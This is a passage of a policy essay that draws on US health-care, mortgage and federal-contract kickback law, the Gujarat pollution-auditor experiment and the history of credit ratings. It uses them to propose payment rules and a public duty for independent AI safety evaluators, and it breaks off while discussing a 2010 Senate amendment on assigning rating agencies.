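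The law firm Frier Levitt explains that rebates stay lawful under the new law if the benefit manager passes them on in full and follows Medicare's reporting rules. Some commenters on the 2019 proposal had recommended this. In the example, the insurer would now receive the whole $200, and drug A would cost it $175 instead of $195. The patient would still pay $125. Congress has removed the benefit manager's direct reason to favour drug A but made the drug an even better deal for the insurer that employs the benefit manager.

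CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, proposed rules on 16 October 2026 that include the flat-fee limits (Casolo, 2026, *CMS proposes public scores for Medicare Advantage provider directories*). Most of the changes would take effect in 2028 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *CMS proposes rule to clean up MA provider directories*). The Labor Department has finished a separate rule for employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. From 2027, benefit managers will have to give those employers a broad range of data on their own fees and compensation (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Labor Department finalizes sweeping PBM disclosure rule*).

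It is difficult to define a benefit manager's affiliates, but the definition matters because a sister company might take a percentage of the drug price if the benefit manager can't. McDermott+'s *IRA implementation and PBM reform are specials on CMS’s drug pricing menu* lists the businesses that CMS has asked about, including wholesalers, mail-order pharmacies, data vendors and consultants. An AI law would need a similar definition. Otherwise an evaluator could charge a modest flat fee for its report while its sister company sold the same developer $2 million of security advice.

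There is suggestive evidence that changing the payment rules can change what a gatekeeper chooses, even when it has its own product to sell. CVS Health and Optum Rx own companies that sell their own versions of ustekinumab, a drug for conditions such as psoriasis. Novotny and Platt point out that owning a version seems to help it get onto formularies outside Medicare. In Part D, however, CVS's version got no coverage, and Optum's appeared in only 0.4 percent of plans from its sister company UnitedHealth. They attribute this to the Inflation Reduction Act, which changed who pays for expensive drugs in Part D and may have made these products less profitable there.

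### Conditions for paying a contractor

The contractor safe harbour ("personal services and management contracts") suits evaluators better because it covers payment for work. It requires a written contract that runs for at least a year, lists all the services, and covers no more work than the payer reasonably needs. The method of payment must be set in advance, and pay must be at fair market value. Pay can't reflect referrals or other federal health business between the parties, and the work can't involve promoting anything illegal.

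Most of this would carry over fairly easily to AI evaluation. A written list of services would make it harder to invent work afterwards to justify a payment. The limit on unnecessary work would stop a developer from rewarding a friendly evaluator with studies it doesn't need, even at a fair daily rate. Because the parties have to fix only the method of payment in advance, an evaluator could charge $3,000 a day without knowing how long the tests will take.

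The one-year minimum term would be awkward for AI evaluations, many of which last only a few weeks. Its purpose is to make it harder for a hospital to adjust a doctor's pay every month to match the number of referrals. A better rule for AI might allow short contracts but forbid the parties to raise the rate for the same work within a year.

The condition on referrals would need more than a small edit. If a developer offered an evaluator an extra $100,000 for a pass, a copied safe harbour might protect the bonus. A pass is arguably neither a referral nor business between the developer and the evaluator, since its value comes from the developer's sales to other people. An AI version should state that pay can't depend on what the evaluator finds or on whether the developer releases the model.

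The suspended safe harbour for the fees of pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) has better wording for this situation. It requires a fixed payment that is not a percentage of sales. The fee also can't reflect business "between the manufacturer and the PBM's health plans", which are the clients the PBM is supposed to serve. For an AI evaluator, the equivalent group is the customers, investors and officials who rely on its report.

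Benefit managers would also have to tell each health plan every year what services they had performed for each manufacturer. They would have to disclose their fees for those services to the government only if it asked. An AI law could reasonably require evaluators to publish their fees from the developer in the report itself. Evaluators might object that competitors would see their prices, but readers have a stronger claim to know that the author of a $200,000 safety report also received $3 million for other work.

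None of these conditions would stop a developer from punishing a harsh report by hiring someone else next year.

### In an audit, the developer is the buyer

A drug manufacturer that pays a rebate is cutting the price of what it sells. In an audit, the developer buys testing from the evaluator, so its payment to the evaluator is the price itself. An exemption for discounts would cover what the developer saves when the evaluator charges less than usual.

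Suppose an audit costs an evaluator $600,000 to do properly and the usual price is $1 million. To win a new client, the evaluator offers the first audit for $500,000. Under a discount exemption copied from the Anti-Kickback Statute, it could protect itself from liability by putting the price in writing and showing the reduction on the invoice. But it would have to lose $100,000 or do less testing. If it accepts the loss, it needs another contract to make the money back, which gives it more reason to keep the client happy.

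Discounts in health care can save Medicare money, but when an AI developer gets a discount on a safety audit, the developer keeps the savings, and readers may unknowingly get a worse report.

The new law should not make it illegal for evaluators to charge low prices for honest reasons. A new evaluator may have to undercut established ones to get its first client, and a nonprofit with charitable funding may charge nothing. But if the law forbade only paying for a favourable certificate, it would not need a discount exemption, because an evaluator's price cut would usually fall outside it. The Anti-Kickback Statute needs one because it also forbids giving a buyer something of value to induce a purchase.

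### Sorting five payments to an evaluator

Suppose Congress copied both exemptions, removed the references to Medicare, and added a condition that pay can't depend on findings. The revised exemptions would apply to five common or plausible payments as follows.

| Payment | Discount exemption | Service-fee conditions | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | Doesn't apply to a full price | Meets them if the price is fair and the work is specified | Allow |
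| Bonus for passing | Doesn't apply | Fails | Forbid |
| Discount for a three-year renewal | Probably protected | Meets them only if the lower price is still fair | Allow if the developer can't cancel over a bad report |
| Free model credits | Arguable | Meets them only if the parties count the credits as pay | Allow what the tests need and limit the rest |
| Shares in the developer | Doesn't apply | Fails, because their value may depend on the report | Forbid |

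A fixed fee can still have a hidden condition. If the developer owes $300,000 at the start and another $300,000 when it "accepts" the report, it can delay the second payment until it likes the draft. The second payment should fall due when the evaluator delivers a report that covers the agreed tests, even if the developer dislikes it.

The contractor safe harbour also allows "outcomes-based" payments, which an evaluator might cite to defend a bonus. A hospital can use this provision to reward a doctor for measurably improving patients' care, or for cutting insurers' costs without making care worse. The parties must choose the measures on credible medical grounds. But a bonus for a pass would reward the evaluator's own verdict rather than an independently measured improvement in the model's safety. HHS also refused this protection to drug and device manufacturers, laboratories and benefit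 managers, even when they pay for real improvements.

A bonus for each serious flaw found is harder to judge. It gives the evaluator a reason to search more thoroughly, and software companies commonly pay outsiders for finding security holes. But it is still a contingent fee, and it could tempt an evaluator to exaggerate. It would be safer to pay such bonuses to researchers who report flaws privately than to a firm that also issues the certificate.

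Whether a discount for a three-year renewal would be protected depends on the details. Suppose the price falls from $1 million to $800,000 a year if the developer commits to three years. In health care, the discount safe harbour might not protect a similar deal for a hospital, because a hospital must earn its discount on purchases within a single financial year. But a version of the law copied for AI would probably treat a developer as an ordinary buyer, for whom written terms are enough.

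A binding three-year commitment could help the evaluator stay honest, because the evaluator can write a harsh report in the first year and still receive $1.6 million over the next two. If the developer can cancel each year without giving a reason, the discount offers no such protection and leaves the evaluator with less money for testing. So the right to cancel probably matters more than the size of the discount.

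Free credits for using a model are partly a tool and partly a payment. When HHS wrote the first safe harbours, it proposed that a payment with several purposes must meet the conditions for each purpose. Suppose a developer pays a $400,000 fee and adds $200,000 in credits, of which the tests need only $50,000. The fee may be acceptable by itself, but the remaining $150,000 in credits would need its own justification, such as extra testing that the contract describes.

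The credits differ from an ordinary discount, although the evaluator could call them one because it is the developer's customer in this part of the deal. A discount normally encourages a customer to buy more, while these credits might encourage the evaluator to write a more favourable report. A better model for an exemption is the safe harbour for electronic prescribing, which lets hospitals and some others give doctors equipment and software that is "necessary and used solely" for handling prescriptions. An AI law could likewise exempt model access that the evaluator needs for the agreed tests and uses for nothing else. Evaluators that depend on free access for their other research would lose it, and the law might need to let them get it from a public fund.

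The statute's safe harbour for investments would be the worst exemption to copy for AI evaluators. It protects dividends and other returns from a large health care company if, among other conditions, the investor bought the shares on terms open to the public. This makes some sense for a doctor who owns a few shares in a huge hospital chain, because the doctor's referrals will hardly affect the dividend. But a similar rule for AI would let an evaluator buy shares in Google on the stock exchange and then assess Google's models.

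The rules for smaller companies would be even less suitable. They allow people who can send a company business to own up to 40 percent of each class of its investments, subject to other conditions. An evaluator that owns 40 percent of a small AI developer should not be certifying its model. If the stake were worth $3 million and an adverse report cut its value by a fifth, the evaluator would lose $600,000, perhaps more than its fee. The simplest rule is to bar evaluators, and the staff who work on an evaluation, from holding shares in the developer, options, or promises of future shares.

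### Fair market value with few evaluators

Fair market value is easiest to find when many people buy and sell similar things. Frontier AI evaluation has few buyers and sellers, their contracts are usually confidential, and the work varies a lot. A regulator who knew the price of a week of questions about biological weapons would learn very little about the right price for a two-month audit of security controls. Even if the regulator could see every contract, some of the prices might include a reward for leniency.

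CMS faces a similar problem with benefit managers. McGuireWoods' *CMS Seeks Details on Fees, Affiliates, and Data* (2026) lists fair market value among the six topics on which the agency sought public comment in June. CMS also asked whether valuation methods account for market concentration and for common ownership between benefit managers and other companies in the supply chain. According to the National Law Review, this may mean the agency is worried about inflated prices. Frier Levitt's *Stakeholder Alert* predicts a dispute over the law's key definitions. The market for AI evaluation is concentrated on both sides, so an evaluator with rare skills could charge too much, or a developer with few rivals for the evaluator's services could pay too little.

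The safe harbour for renting office space defines fair market value as the general commercial value of the property, without anything extra for being close to a source of referrals. A laboratory can therefore pay a doctor the ordinary rent for a room, but it cannot pay extra for being near the doctor's patients. The fair price of an audit should likewise exclude what a pass is worth to the developer. The prospect of $50 million in sales from a certificate would not justify paying the evaluator $5 million.

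A regulator could instead start from the cost of the work. If six people spend ten weeks on an audit at $5,000 per person per week, their time costs $300,000. Computing and overheads add $200,000, and a 20 percent markup brings the price to $600,000. A fee of $900,000 would look suspicious.

But people who can test frontier models can often earn very high salaries at the companies they test. If the right figure is $10,000 a week, the same audit costs $960,000 and a fee of $900,000 is slightly low. The salaries developers pay their own staff therefore influence the fair price of an audit. A cost-based method could rule out a $5 million fee for this work, but it couldn't reliably establish whether the fair price was $600,000 or $900,000.

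Congress has barred HHS OIG from deciding in its advisory opinions whether a price is fair market value, so asking the regulator in advance would not settle the matter. A new law could drop that restriction. It could also require evaluators to send every contract to a regulator, which would publish typical price ranges for common kinds of work. With only a few dozen contracts a year, the ranges would be wide at first, and readers might easily guess which developer had paid what.

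The statute's safe harbour for referral services, which help patients find a doctor, requires every participant to pay the same fee, based only on what the service costs to run rather than on market prices. An AI version could charge developers by a common formula, such as a set amount per week of testing, so that no developer could pay more for a friendlier evaluator. The formula would need adjusting for difficult models, and a fee set too low would drive good evaluators out.

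If developers and evaluators keep negotiating their own fees, the safe harbour should at least require evaluators to record their hours and computing costs. A regulator could then see whether $900,000 had paid for six weeks of work or sixty, even if it and the evaluator never agreed on exactly what a week's work was worth.

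## Kickback laws outside Medicare: laboratories, mortgages and federal contracts

Congress has passed kickback laws for markets outside Medicare, so it could pass one for AI evaluation. The Eliminating Kickbacks in Recovery Act of 2018 covers laboratories and addiction treatment, the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act of 1974 covers home loans, and the Anti-Kickback Act of 1986 covers federal contracts. An ordinary fee for an AI safety audit falls outside all of them, although the 1986 act might cover some audits of models that the government buys. These laws are also meant for cases where the person taking the money is supposed to be acting for somebody other than the payer, which is usually not true of an AI evaluator.

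### Laboratories and addiction treatment

The 2018 act bars a laboratory from paying a doctor $50 for each privately insured patient the doctor refers, which the Anti-Kickback Statute generally does not. The U.S. Code's *Title 18* (2023) makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully pay or take remuneration for referring patients to a laboratory, an addiction clinic, or a recovery home (shared housing free of alcohol and illegal drugs). Each offence can bring a fine of up to $200,000 and up to ten years in prison.

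Much of the wording comes from the Anti-Kickback Statute, but Congress replaced the link to federal health programmes with a link to any public or private health plan, for services "in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce". A law on AI evaluation could also rely on interstate commerce, without requiring a federal payment, because developers sell their models nationwide.

Congress limited the 2018 act to a list of businesses, so it doesn't cover a surgeon who pays for referrals of privately insured patients. An AI law would need similar limits, perhaps a list of the models and certificates it covers, or it would make much ordinary consulting legally risky.

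The 2018 act doesn't provide triple damages or whistleblower rewards, and the False Claims Act doesn't apply when the money belongs to a private insurer. Kim notes that there have been few prosecutions. The lack of a reward may be one reason, though the act also doesn't cover conduct that the Anti-Kickback Statute already prohibits.

The 2018 act's exemptions are stricter about pay than those of the Anti-Kickback Statute, which exempts wages to genuine employees even if they earn commission. The 2018 act exempts pay to employees and contractors only if it doesn't vary with the number of people referred, the number of tests or the amount billed. It also adopts HHS's safe harbour for contractors, but only as it stood in October 2018, when the parties had to fix the total pay in advance. HHS has since relaxed that condition, so a contract can now satisfy the newer version and fail the older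 one. An AI law that adopted a safe harbour should state whether later changes to it apply.

### Mark Schena's marketers

Mark Schena ran Arrayit, a small laboratory in Northern California that tested blood for allergies. Judge Daniel Bress (2025), in *USA v. Schena*, wrote for the Ninth Circuit that Schena believed he could bill insurers up to $10,000 for a full set of tests, which cost Arrayit a small fraction of that. Arrayit tested for 120 allergens, the most its machine could process, although most patients needed far fewer tests.

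Schena paid marketers a percentage of the revenue they brought in. He told them to approach "naïve" doctors, such as chiropractors and naturopaths, who knew little about allergies. The marketers claimed the blood test was far superior to a skin test, although it could show only exposure to an allergen, not an allergy.

When the pandemic reduced demand in 2020, Schena started selling COVID tests and bundled them with allergy tests. One patient wrote "COVID test only" on her form, but Arrayit tested her for allergies anyway and billed her insurance nearly $5,300 for it.

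Between October 2018 and June 2020, Arrayit billed public and private insurers more than $77 million, and the insurers paid about $2.7 million of it. A jury convicted Schena of health care fraud, securities fraud and paying kickbacks, and the judge sentenced him to eight years in prison. The kickback charges concerned two payments to one marketer, Marc Jablonski.

On appeal, Schena argued that the 2018 act covers only payments to people who refer patients, or at least deal with them directly. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because the act forbids paying "directly or indirectly" to induce a referral, and a laboratory can do that by paying someone to influence the doctor. The judges also worried that Schena's reading would let people evade the law by using a go-between. An AI law would face the same risk if it covered only payments to evaluators, since a developer could pay a consultant who helps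 draft the report.

But the judges did not make every sales commission a crime. They read "induce" as requiring some wrongful influence. Paying a doctor for a referral is wrongful in itself. Paying a marketer a percentage is not, but it becomes unlawful if the laboratory directs the marketer to mislead doctors about the tests, as Schena did. The judges left other kinds of undue influence for future cases. The ruling is consistent with *Sorensen*, in which the doctors freely rejected most of the marketers' orders.

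An evaluator who issues a certificate is more like the doctor than the marketer, because the evaluator decides whether the developer gets it. If an AI law used "induce" in the same way, paying for a pass would be wrongful in itself, and prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone had lied. The developer could still pay its salespeople commission, even if they showed customers a favourable report, as long as it didn't tell them to misrepresent its findings.

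### Referral fees in home lending

Home buyers usually pay for several services they know little about, such as title insurance, and very few shop around for them. Section 8 of the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act of 1974, printed in the U.S. Code as *Prohibition against kickbacks and unearned fees* (2011), forbids giving or accepting a "fee, kickback, or thing of value" under an agreement to refer this kind of business. It applies to "federally related" mortgages, which include most American home loans.

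Section 8 allows triple damages even when the government has lost nothing. The payer and the recipient are jointly liable to the borrower for three times what the borrower paid for the service, so an unlawful referral for a $600 service can cost them $1,800. An AI developer's customers don't pay a separate charge for its safety audit, but a law could base damages on the evaluator's fee. A developer and evaluator that corrupted a $1 million audit would then together owe $3 million.

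Section 8 also exempts any "bona fide" payment "for services actually performed", which would seem to suit AI evaluators. A long dispute over the mortgage lender PHH depended on what "bona fide" means.

Borrowers who finance more than 80 percent of a home's value usually have to buy mortgage insurance, which protects the lender if they default. The borrower pays the premiums, but the lender picks the insurer. PHH set up a subsidiary, Atrium, that sold reinsurance to these insurers, agreeing to cover some of their losses in return for part of the borrowers' premiums. Atrium had no employees of its own and made more than $150 million in profit.

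The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces section 8, found that PHH chose insurers according to whether they bought from Atrium. The CFPB's *Decision of the Director* (2015) describes what happened when they stopped buying or tried to pay less:

- In 2003 the insurer Genworth announced that it would pay less for reinsurance. Within weeks, PHH cut Genworth's share of its referrals to a third of what it had been. Genworth never carried out the plan, but it took several years to get its share back.
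- Another insurer, UGI, ended its agreement with Atrium in May 2008. PHH's referrals to UGI fell by more than 99 percent over the next six months. When the two companies made a new agreement that November, a senior PHH executive ordered staff to restore UGI's referrals six minutes after hearing the news.

An AI developer could put the same pressure on an evaluator by withholding contracts, without ever paying more than the market price.

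An administrative judge had already found that PHH broke the law. Richard Cordray, the CFPB's director, agreed and raised the amount PHH had to give up from $6.4 million to $109 million, as Orrick's *DC circuit upholds CFPB constitutionality but rejects its interpretation of RESPA* explains. Cordray argued that "bona fide" refers to the purpose of a payment, so an insurer that bought reinsurance to get referrals was partly paying for the referrals, even at a fair price. He found that the insurers would not have bought the reinsurance without the referrals.

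In 2016 a panel of the D.C. Circuit threw out the order. According to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit Panel Rejects CFPB's RESPA Interpretation and Alters its Structure* (2016), the judges held that a bona fide payment is one of reasonable market value. They acknowledged that PHH had tied its referrals to the purchase of reinsurance but said the law did not forbid this. The full court reinstated that reading in January 2018 (Goodwin's *D.C. Circuit Issues Long-awaited Decision in PHH Corp. v. CFPB* (2018)). In June the CFPB, under a new acting director, dropped the case. *CFPB drops mortgage lender kickback case* (Svelnis, 2018) reports that the dismissal order accepted that PHH had done nothing illegal even if it had traded referrals for reinsurance business, provided the price was reasonable.

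The panel's reading has some advantages. A company can compare its prices with the market's more easily than it can prove its motives. Because section 8 carries criminal penalties, companies should be able to tell what it forbids. The housing department, which enforced the law before the CFPB, had also suggested in a 1997 letter that these arrangements were acceptable at a fair price. The panel held that the order against PHH violated due process.

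But this reading lets a company sell its referrals by requiring the buyer to purchase something else at the market price. In health care, that would be a kickback under *Greber* if one purpose of the purchase was to obtain referrals. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million, the ordinary price for an audit, and promises three more contracts if the model passes. This promise might be legal under an AI law that copied the exemption in section 8, if courts read it as the D.C. Circuit did.

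The law would also be hard to enforce. The law firm Foley & Lardner points out that the D.C. Circuit required the CFPB to prove that a payment exceeded market value. With so few AI audits to compare, a regulator could rarely prove that.

An AI law should therefore exempt payments only if they are solely for the work. The CFPB's *Prohibition against kickbacks and unearned fees*, a regulation under section 8, states that a referral "is not a compensable service", apart from one listed exception, so a company can't defend a referral fee by showing that everyone else pays the same. An AI law could also state that giving a developer a passing result is not a compensable service.

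### AI models sold to the government

The Anti-Kickback Act of 1986 is a separate law from the Anti-Kickback Statute, despite the similar name. It applies to work for any federal agency, including the Defense Department, so it is the most likely of these laws to cover a payment to an AI evaluator.

Under *Title 41* of the U.S. Code, anyone can be the payer of a kickback, but the recipient must be a prime contractor (a company with a government contract), a subcontractor, or an employee or agent of either. The payment must be meant to improperly win or reward "favorable treatment" concerning a government contract or a subcontract under one. The *Anti-Kickback Act of 1986* originally included payments made "directly or indirectly". A later rewrite omitted those words as unnecessary, so paying through a go-between is presumably still forbidden.

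In a typical case, a parts supplier bribes a purchasing manager at an aircraft manufacturer to use its parts in a military plane. The federal procurement regulation *Subcontractor kickbacks* describes the law as meant to deter subcontractors from paying kickbacks and contractors from accepting them. When a developer bribes an evaluator, the money goes the other way, but the law's definition of a kickback also includes money given to a subcontractor.

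Suppose the Defense Department buys a model for $40 million under a contract that requires an outside test before delivery. The developer pays an evaluator $500,000 for the test and secretly promises another $100,000 for a pass. The kickback law for federal contracts might prohibit this arrangement. The evaluator is a subcontractor because it provides a service under the government's contract, and a pass that lets the developer deliver the model is plausibly "favorable treatment". A defence lawyer would reply that Congress was worried about suppliers paying bribes to win contracts, not about test results. The text doesn't define "favorable treatment", so a court could accept either reading.

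Now suppose the developer pays the same $100,000 for a favourable public report on a model it sells to everyone. Six months later, the Defense Department reads the report and buys the model for $40 million. The 1986 act would not apply, even if the bribe influenced the purchase, because the evaluator never worked under a government contract and there was no contract to influence when the developer paid. The act's definition of a subcontractor includes companies that sell "general supplies" to a prime contractor, but a safety test is a service.

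The act would apply most clearly if the Defense Department hired the evaluator directly. The evaluator would then be a prime contractor, and the developer would be paying it to obtain favourable treatment in connection with its own contract, so the usual direction of payment would not matter.

A contractor or subcontractor with reasonable grounds to suspect a kickback must report it in writing to the government. This duty would be useful in an AI law, especially one without rewards for whistleblowers. Many contractors must also have procedures to prevent and detect kickbacks, but contracts for commercial products and services are exempt. An AI model that the developer sells to the public would often qualify as a commercial product, though the ban on kickbacks would still apply.

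### A secret payment for a false certificate

More general bribery laws would cover some payments to evaluators. Many states have commercial bribery laws that forbid paying employees without their employer's knowledge to influence their work. If a developer secretly paid $50,000 to the lead tester at an evaluation firm, who then wrote a false certificate, that would be a fairly clear violation.

Federal prosecutors could also consider honest-services fraud, the use of the mail or electronic communications in a scheme to deprive someone of another person's honest services. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited this offence to bribes and kickbacks. It normally involves betraying someone to whom the recipient owed a duty, and the tester owed such a duty to the firm.

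If the developer pays the $50,000 to the firm itself and its owner agrees, the case is much weaker. Commercial bribery law probably doesn't apply, because the employer knows about the payment even though the public doesn't. An honest-services fraud charge would probably fail too, unless prosecutors could show that the firm owed a duty to the people who relied on its certificate.

Prosecutors might do better charging wire fraud if the developer used a certificate it knew was false to get customers' money. But they would then have to prove that the certificate was false and that the developer knew it, which a kickback law is supposed to make unnecessary.

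Congress could instead protect AI certificates with a law modeled on the federal sports bribery statute. That statute makes it a crime to influence a sporting contest by bribery, with up to five years in prison, and doesn't require anyone to have betrayed an employer. Congress would still have to distinguish a bribe from a fee. That distinction is harder to draw for an evaluator than for a referee because the developer may lawfully pay the evaluator.

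### Whom an evaluator works for

Kamal Patel was supposed to act for his patients when the home health company paid him, just as a purchasing manager at a government contractor is supposed to act for the employer when taking a supplier's money. In both cases, an outsider pays someone to neglect an existing duty.

Mortgage lending fits this pattern less well, because a lender isn't normally the borrower's representative. But borrowers depend on the lender's choice of insurer, and section 8 in effect gives the lender a duty not to sell that choice. Congress can therefore create a duty in the same law that punishes people for breaching it.

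An AI evaluator usually has a contract only with the developer. It owes the developer the agreed work and, in most cases, confidentiality. If the developer pays for a lenient report, the evaluator that writes one has given its client what it asked for. The report may mislead a hospital or a bank, but the evaluator typically hasn't promised them anything. A kickback law for AI evaluation would therefore first have to give evaluators a duty to the public.

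The law can require people to serve someone other than the person who pays them. Section 8 mentions arrangements in which a borrower pays for an appraiser whom the lender chose to represent its interest. Accountants are a closer comparison. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court said that an independent auditor who certifies a public company's accounts owes "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public, even though the company pays for the audit.

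The law could require AI evaluators to report honestly what they tested and found whenever they issue a certificate for others to rely on, and no contract could waive this duty. It would then prohibit developers from paying evaluators to breach this duty and evaluators from accepting such payments. The duty should not cover private advice or force evaluators to publish dangerous details, such as a method for getting a model to help make a pathogen.

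The strongest objection is that a duty to the public could expose evaluators to huge lawsuits. If every customer who lost money could sue, a nonprofit with ten staff might face claims far larger than its $1 million fee, and careful evaluators might stop issuing certificates. Congress could reduce this risk by letting only a regulator enforce the duty, with fixed penalties. A regulator with little money or interest might never bring a case, but relying on a regulator still seems better than allowing unlimited private lawsuits, at least while the field is small.

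An evaluator with a clear duty to the public would still want the developer to renew its contract. The duty would be easier to keep if someone other than the developer chose and paid the evaluator.

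## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: what changes when the client no longer chooses and pays

When factories in the Indian state of Gujarat could no longer choose and pay their own pollution auditors, the auditors reported the truth much more often. The auditors also got better pay and faced spot checks, which may explain part of the improvement. A ban on kickbacks alone would probably have achieved much less, because a factory could still have hired a lenient auditor at an ordinary price.

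The Gujarat study is a good reason to let someone other than the developer choose an AI evaluator. It is weaker evidence of how much more honest safety reports would become, because a model's safety is harder to measure than the smoke from a boiler.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The Gujarat High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each highly polluting plant had to hire an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

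The system had several safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

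A fair-market-value test would not have caught this, because a plant that paid 24,000 rupees was paying what everyone else paid.

### The experiment

The researchers and the regulator studied 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
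- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

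Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with true pollution in both groups.

The old reports were very inaccurate. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for dust, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. Someone inventing a reading might well put it just below the limit, where it would pass without looking suspiciously low.

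Across eight air and water pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85 percent of readings as within the limit, when the true share was about 56 percent. The difference, 28.8 percentage points, is the rate of false passes. The table shows how the new system changed this rate and the other main results. The standard deviations measure how much pollution readings vary, and the intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

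| Outcome | Change under the new system | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| False passes | Down 23.4 points, from 28.8 to 5.4 | 15.8 to 31.0 points |
| Under-reporting of pollution levels | Down 0.21 standard deviations, from 0.30 to 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.35 |
| Actual pollution | Down 0.21 standard deviations | 0.02 to 0.41 |
| Share of readings truly within the limit | Up 2.7 points | Down 2.6 to up 8.0 points |

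The fall in false passes is large and fairly certain. Around 30 percent of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When the researchers adjusted for this, the fall was still 19 percentage points.

Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so the improvement didn't come just from more honest firms joining the experiment. Their honesty depended heavily on who had hired them and whether anyone checked, which suggests that finding evaluators of good character may not be enough to solve the problem in AI.

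The fall in actual pollution is less certain. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the number of readings within the limit did not clearly rise.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, more than 70 percent of the time it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity. For readings less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest report, and they reduced their pollution the most.

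### What the experiment can't separate

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the repeat measurements together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. Citing the 81 percent fall in false passes as the effect of taking away the client's choice would therefore be a mistake.

The bonus began a year after the other changes, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus started, which suggests that it made auditors more accurate. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so another change at the same time could explain the jump. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent spot check there, which is tentative evidence that the checks had their own effect.

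Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business, even with some spot checks. Without spot checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or hand part of it back to the plant. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor would be tempted to invent the readings.

This seems right because the old system's three-year limit forced plants to change auditors but still let them choose the next one. Rotation alone is therefore unlikely to fix AI evaluation.

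In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment to the whole state. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials have any say, and plants pay a fixed fee. Plants are paying again, but they can't choose their auditor or negotiate the price. The researchers tested a different arrangement, so the statewide results could be better or worse than theirs.

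India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August 2025 that also require random assignment. But the rules also allow auditors to do audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company behind the project. They don't explain how this fits with random assignment, and they leave audit fees to later guidelines. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. An AI law could avoid the confusion over assignment by stating that an audit by an evaluator the developer chose can't support a certificate.

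### When bond issuers started paying for their ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Like an AI evaluator's report, a rating is partly a matter of judgement, and many people rely on it without checking it. Investors originally paid for ratings. According to Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete*, this ended in the 1970s partly because photocopiers made it easy for investors to share a rating that only one of them had bought. The agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

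Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did so in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bonds can't explain the rise, because Moody's rated the same bonds.

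The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to cut an issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

The study shows that ratings rose when the issuer paid, but not that they became false. An agency that works for the issuer may learn more about it, and there is some evidence that ratings paid for by issuers became better at predicting defaults. In Gujarat, by contrast, repeat measurements showed whether the auditors' reports were false.

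By the 2000s, rating agencies were earning a lot from rating complicated securities built from mortgages and other loans. Many of those ratings were far too high. In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices of these securities, nearly a third of which had held its top rating, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Bond Rating Agencies* (2021).

The Brookings paper points out that ordinary corporate bonds didn't have the same problem. They had many issuers, so an agency could lose one as a client without much harm, but a handful of firms issued most of the complicated products. Evaluators of frontier AI models also have few potential clients, so they are closer to the agencies that rated mortgage securities.

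### The plan to assign rating agencies

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to stop issuers from shopping for high ratings. HousingWire reported that a new board would choose which agency gave each financial product its first rating.

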